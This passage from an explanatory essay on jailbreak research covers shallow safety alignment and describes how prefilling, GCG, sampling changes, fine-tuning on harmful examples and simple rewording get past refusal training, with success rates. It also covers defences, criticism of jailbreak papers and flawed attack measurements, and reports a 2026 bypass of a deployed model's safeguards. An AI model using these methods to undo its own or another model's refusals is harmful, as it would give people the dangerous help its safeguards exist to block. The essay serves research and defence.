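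where p is the safety-trained model's probability and q the base model's. It is zero if the models agree completely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.2, the divergence is about 1.54. If the probabilities later in the answer are 0.02 and 0.01, it is only 0.004.

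For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They also showed that the opening words of an answer strongly affect whether a model refuses. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with one of five short refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. A model can therefore become much safer in ordinary use just by learning to begin with such a phrase.

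Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening).

If a model has a 0.001 probability of opening with harmful text and a 0.9 probability of continuing once it has, the probability of a full harmful answer is only 0.0009, and the model looks safe. But an attacker who can force the opening raises that probability to 0.9. People who write example answers for training don't normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. When the model learns from ratings of its own answers, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

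*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same problem. The earlier tokens of a harmful answer make a harmful continuation likely, and under the paper's assumptions this leaves only a weak training signal at later positions. The model's predictions at those positions therefore stay close to the base model's after each training step, so the next step has little effect on them either.

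### One cause for several weaknesses

Researchers already knew several ways to undo refusals, and shallow alignment connects them:

- In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. With five tokens of a harmful answer in place, safety-trained Llama-2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.
- GCG searches for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. It doesn't need to make the whole harmful answer likely, because the model tends to continue once it has begun.
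- Sampling attacks change how randomly the model picks its tokens and try repeatedly, until one answer happens not to begin with a refusal.
- Fine-tuning attacks train the model further on harmful examples. Six gradient steps on 100 examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens.

The interventions are stronger evidence, because predicting new results is harder than explaining known attacks. If the first few tokens matter so much, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by penalizing changes to the model's predictions, much more heavily for the first five tokens than for the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2 answered harmfully in 4.6% of cases with the penalty and 88.9% without it. With the penalty, the model could still learn harmless tasks,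 though its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

They also trained Llama-2 to recover after starting a harmful answer. Half of the training examples began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. In the other half, the refusal came at once, as in ordinary refusal training. The researchers used only 256 of these refusal examples, along with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them.

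| Attack on Llama-2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal examples rather than their depth, because the table compares the new model with one that had neither. The deeper training also did not stop fine-tuning attacks that used harmful data.

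ICLR (2025) gave the paper one of its three Outstanding Paper awards, from an initial pool of 36 candidates. The same conference published the past-tense study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the award-winning paper, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

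### How deep is deep enough?

Later tests used much longer harmful openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with the deeper training refused 47 to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original almost never refused. But the modified version refused less often as the openings grew longer, so the training had mostly moved the point of failure further into the answer.

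Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still reflected whether an answer was harmful. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and examined the activity there. From that activity, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens into the answer. The information needed for a refusal was still present at that point, but the model did not normally use it to refuse.

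Two studies from 2026 changed the training instead. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 2026) ordered the training examples from easy to hard, by how well the untrained model already matched the safe answer. This made unsafe text less likely well beyond the first few tokens and lowered the average success rate of five jailbreaks by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard training. The models had 8 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger ones would benefit as much.

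*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Repeating the per-token measurement showed that the effect of training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or more harmful. The design removes the dependence on a refusal's opening words, but much of the model's safety now depends on the decision.

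### How shallow alignment resembles the linear explanation

Like the linear explanation behind FGSM, shallow alignment traces several apparently separate failures to one property of the model and predicts what should happen when that property changes. The evidence for shallow alignment is more direct in one respect, because Qi and colleagues could compare a model token by token before and after safety training, while Goodfellow and colleagues had to infer from attacks that networks were close to linear.

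The defenses later showed similar limits, but for different reasons. Image classifiers trained on one-step attacks failed against attacks with more steps, and language models trained on short harmful openings did worse with longer ones. One-step training could distort a classifier's gradients and make it appear robust when it wasn't. The deeper refusal training gave real protection that weakened when the openings were longer than those used in training.

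The comparison is also weak because FGSM followed from the linear explanation, while most of the attacks that shallow alignment explains came before that explanation. Shallow alignment also doesn't explain why a past-tense question gets the model to start answering instead of refusing, since the question doesn't force the model to begin in any particular way. Shallow alignment can explain why the model then continues, but the missed refusal at the start looks more like mismatched generalisation.

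## When a simple jailbreak counts as a finding

The past-tense and shallow-alignment studies are part of a large literature on jailbreaks, much of which reports another way to get past refusal training. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the security researcher Javier Rando argued that most new papers of this kind no longer help explain why language models fail.

### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

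Rando credits the early jailbreaks with exposing a real weakness, and GCG with showing that text found with gradients could work against models it was not made for. Since then, he argues, the field has turned into a contest for slightly higher attack success rates. A typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to some method and shows that a variant works 5% more often. Yet researchers who test robustness still use the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors.

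He compares this with the history of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. After a famous article explained how to exploit this, the work that mattered introduced new kinds of exploit, such as making a program run code it already contains, or new defences. Security researchers did not write hundreds of papers with further examples.

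The version of the post on ICLR Blogposts says that a jailbreak paper at a major conference should do the following:

- Break a model or defence that is supposed to be robust, using requests that the developer's policy really forbids.
- Avoid repeating known weaknesses. A new fictional scenario or a new encoding does not qualify, nor does a small change that gets an old attack past a patch.
- Explore new threat models, such as attacks on models that also take images or on agents.

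The list does not specify whether a paper must meet every criterion. FGSM would have done badly on all of them in 2014. Nobody had claimed that the networks it fooled were robust, Szegedy and colleagues had already reported the weakness, and the threat model was much the same as theirs. FGSM was valuable because it came with an explanation that others could test. Rando wants papers to show how security fails, but his criteria mostly concern what a paper attacks rather than what it explains.

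Colleagues raised several objections, which Rando added to the post. Some said authors judge their own work badly and will usually think theirs is the exception, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agreed, but thought such a post could still make authors reflect. Others defended incremental work because it draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but would rather people worked on problems where their effort makes more difference.

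A further objection was that models are becoming harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, gave some evidence for this. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against the attacks the testers tried, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Rando had accepted in 2025 that systems were getting more robust in practice. He attributed this mostly to closed systems with many components, which outsiders find hard to examine, and warned that nobody had solved worst-case robustness.

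### How much is new in a new jailbreak

Rando's complaint about repetition rests on his reading of the field. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, measured the repetition by breaking published jailbreaks down into "skills", such as presenting a request as academic work. The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* describes the procedure:

1. Collect the attacks in 32 papers from November 2022 to November 2024.
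2. Extract the skills that each attack uses, with an automated pipeline. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.
3. Take the attacks from before 15 August 2024 and compress their skills into a short dictionary of recurring elements. The final dictionary had about 397, and language models wrote a description of each.
4. Try to rebuild the skills in the later attacks from this dictionary.

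The compression uses a standard method called sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each item as a weighted sum of dictionary elements,

skill ≈ w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₃₉₇e₃₉₇,

where nearly all the weights are zero. Skills from the later attacks needed only about five to seven elements on average. As the dictionary drew on more attacks, its explanations of unseen skills improved and then levelled off, which suggests that each new paper was adding less.

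The later attacks in the test span only about three months. The result also depends on how broadly the pipeline describes a skill, because two different tricks look alike if the description is general enough. A combination of old elements can still be new. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five of the dictionary's 397 elements, so the dictionary could describe many attacks that nobody has thought of.

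A more basic limit is that the dictionary covers what an attacker does to a request but not what a researcher learns from it. Rewriting a request in the past tense might well reduce to a few old elements, but the experiment that trained a model on past-tense refusals would not appear in the dictionary.

Dabas and colleagues also tested whether new jailbreaks recombine old skills. If they do, training a model on many combinations of those skills should protect it against attacks it has not seen. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, this way, and both gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks without refusing many more harmless requests. Covering more skills helped beyond the effect of adding more training data.

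This partly supports the colleagues who defended incremental work. The papers that Rando would rather not see supplied the attacks for the dictionary, and a defender benefits from having a wide range of them. But a defender can use a catalogue of variants without a conference paper on each one, and the levelling-off suggests that further entries add little. Automated research followed the same pattern in *Claudini* (2026), where AI agents produced stronger attacks mainly by recombining and tuning known methods, and rarely introduced new ones.

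### Where the vision record stops applying

Researchers learned a lot about image classifiers from simple attacks, partly because the problem was well defined. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier must limit how much the image changes, because the correct answer depends on the image. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". But a language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so researchers have had no similar reason to limit the attacker. They allow prompts of any form and length, and some let the attacker fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, whereas retraining an image classifier would make attacking it trivial.

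Without an agreed limit on what an attacker may do, it is hard to compare two jailbreaks. It is even unclear which successes count. If a model repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied, its output is harmful but reveals nothing. In vision, Engstrom and colleagues also had to choose their own limits for rotations and shifts, but their rotated images still had a correct label.

There is no such label for harmfulness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests had counted as successes without any jailbreak. They also found that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier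 comparison had treated success rates above 80% in this category as a sign of weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the models may mostly have been answering requests they were allowed to answer.

Developers of closed models update them without notice and surround them with filters, so if an attack stops working after a few months, a researcher cannot tell whether the cause is new training, a new filter or a mistake in the original experiment. In vision, by contrast, Tramèr and colleagues could attack the same network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and find out why it had only seemed robust.

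Text also makes the worst case harder to find. An attacker can change a pixel value gradually but has to replace one token with another, so gradients are a poorer guide. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reported in 2025 that automated attacks typically fell well short of a 100% success rate even on models with no defence, so when an attack on a language model fails, the cause may be a good defence or a poor search. With image classifiers, an attack that fails despite having no limit on the size of the change must be faulty, and researchers used such signs to detect gradient masking.

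### What an attack success rate can hide

Most jailbreak papers rest on a success rate, and the number depends heavily on how many answers the researchers collect. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 answers is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this problem. It reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG, but the new method could use the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one.

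They then sent the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with a setting that made its choice of words very random. For 83% of the requests, an automated judge marked at least one answer as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on this model, but that figure came from a different judge, so the five-point gap means little. For a paper that allows many attempts, repeating the plain request is the natural counterpart of the random-noise control in vision.

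The judge introduces errors of its own. If a share α of a model's answers is really harmful, the expected success rate with one answer per request is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) · α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) · (1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, and they are equally safe, but the second looks 14 points worse.

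Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers. An attack that tries each request 50 times could therefore seem to work on most requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. Four automated judges matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes many small random changes to a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

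The judges probably do better in ordinary use than this suggests. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out refusals that are easy to classify. The main accuracy test also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The paper reports that 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but it gives these as 78% and 22% of the total when they are 22% and 78%. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the flagged answers were false alarms.

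### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, described the vision record as a cautionary tale in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. His example was an image defence from a leading security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and when Carlini ran the attack that came with the defence, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%. He then changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

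By Carlini's count, researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, and they had made very limited progress. Yet image defences are about the easiest kind to check. He said he could find out in two days whether one worked, and he did not think anyone could do this for a language model. When someone asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, he said it might, because text gives an attacker fewer dimensions to work with, but he worried that nobody would know whether a defence had succeeded. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

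Rando, Carlini and colleagues argue that exposing a danger in a real system and advancing scientific understanding are both good purposes for a paper, but that researchers should state which one they are pursuing. They are responding to the view that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. To expose a danger, a loosely defined attack may be enough, provided the harm is clear and immediate. To advance understanding, they recommend studying a narrow problem with exact rules. For jailbreaks, such rules might limit the attacker to adding text of a fixed length or making small changes to a sentence, which would be artificial but useful in the same way as a cap on pixel changes.

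### Three invented abstracts

The opening questions about the 2013 result also help sort jailbreak papers. Did the attack change a belief? Did it come with an explanation that a test could disprove? Did it include a control? Did it lead to later work? For a new paper, the answer to the last question can only be a forecast. The three abstracts below are made up.

Researchers place harmful requests in a new kind of fictional story. They make 20 attempts at each of 100 requests, and one automated judge scores the results. Their success rate is 76%, compared with 71% for an older story.

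Nobody who knows the literature believed that models resist role play, so the result changes no belief. The abstract doesn't explain why this story should work better than the last one. It also lacks the most important control, sending the plain request 20 times. The gain may not be real. With 100 requests per method, treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a true gain of 5 points would take some 600 requests to show up clearly. A slight difference in the judge's false alarms could also produce the gain. A developer may want to add the story to a training set, but other researchers can learn little from the result.

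The same idea could support a better paper if the researchers removed one feature of the story at a time and found that a single feature accounted for nearly all of the effect. Others could then test that explanation on new stories.

The researchers make one simple change to the form of 300 requests. As a control, they make another change that alters equally many words but uses forms common in refusal training. Each version gets the same number of attempts, and people check a sample of the judge's decisions. The success rate is 4% for the original requests, 9% for the control and 58% for the change under study. The researchers then fine-tune the model on refusals of other requests in the changed form, which lowers the 58% rate to 10%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary refusals lowers it only to 50%.

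This attack is no cleverer than the new story, but the experiment rules out several explanations. Rewording in general can't be the cause, because the control barely worked. The model also didn't simply learn to refuse more of everything, because the extra ordinary refusals had little effect. The remaining explanation is a gap in what refusal training covers, and the fine-tuning test could have counted against it. Developers could also use the result directly, if the fine-tuned model still answers harmless requests.

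As with the past tense, the change may make a request more innocent, so people need to check whether the answers contain anything usable. Further examples are also less surprising once researchers know that refusal fails to carry over to one ordinary form of language, and a tenth would be close to what Rando complains about. To count as a finding, a later paper would have to predict the forms of language where refusal fails.

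A published paper reports that six attacks on its defence succeed on no more than 2% of requests. Researchers then apply a two-year-old trick, unchanged, and it succeeds on 70% of the same requests. They use the same judge and number of attempts, and people confirm that the answers are harmful.

The trick is old, so the abstract seems to break Rando's rule against repeating known weaknesses. It still meets his criterion of breaking something that is supposed to be robust, and it contradicts a specific published belief. The controls are simple because the defence's own evaluation supplies most of them, but they still lack a test of the same trick on the undefended model. If it succeeds on 72% of requests there, the defence does almost nothing against it, whereas a rate of 99% would mean the defence gives some protection.

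Breaking a defence corrects earlier claims that it worked, but explaining why it failed takes further work. If the defence is supposed to work by detecting harmful content inside the model, researchers could test whether the jailbreak hides that content or whether the model detects it and answers anyway. Those results would point to different repairs. Athalye and colleagues did this kind of work in computer vision when they traced the failure of seven defences to unusable gradients, and later researchers could look for the same fault in new defences.

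### The practical value of an old trick

Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know whether an attack works, and its novelty hardly matters. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the new model's safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The result showed that the developer had left open a known vulnerability that anyone with access to the model could use, though it taught researchers almost nothing new about refusal training.

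Jailbreak tests do not always need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism tests meant only to show that a failure can happen. One harmful answer, properly checked, is enough. Testers need comparable rates only when they claim that one system is safer than another or that one attack is better.

It can be harder to agree on how serious a jailbreak is than on whether it worked. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a reported method of bypassing safeguards as the apparent reason, and said the company had to disable both models for all customers. The method was very simple. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the government's report, told The Atlantic in an interview quoted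 by Willison (2026) that Fable had refused to examine insecure code, then helped when the request was reworded, and that some manual steps followed. She considered this normal behaviour for a model that helps defenders repair software.

A source familiar with the government's thinking disagreed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. The two sides disagreed about whether the answers were harmful, and neither side's argument depended on whether the rewording was new. Harm is hard to settle when the same help serves people who repair code and people who attack it.

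The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that access returned the next day. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method. Anthropic also introduced a five-level risk scale for cyber jailbreaks and a programme for researchers to report them.
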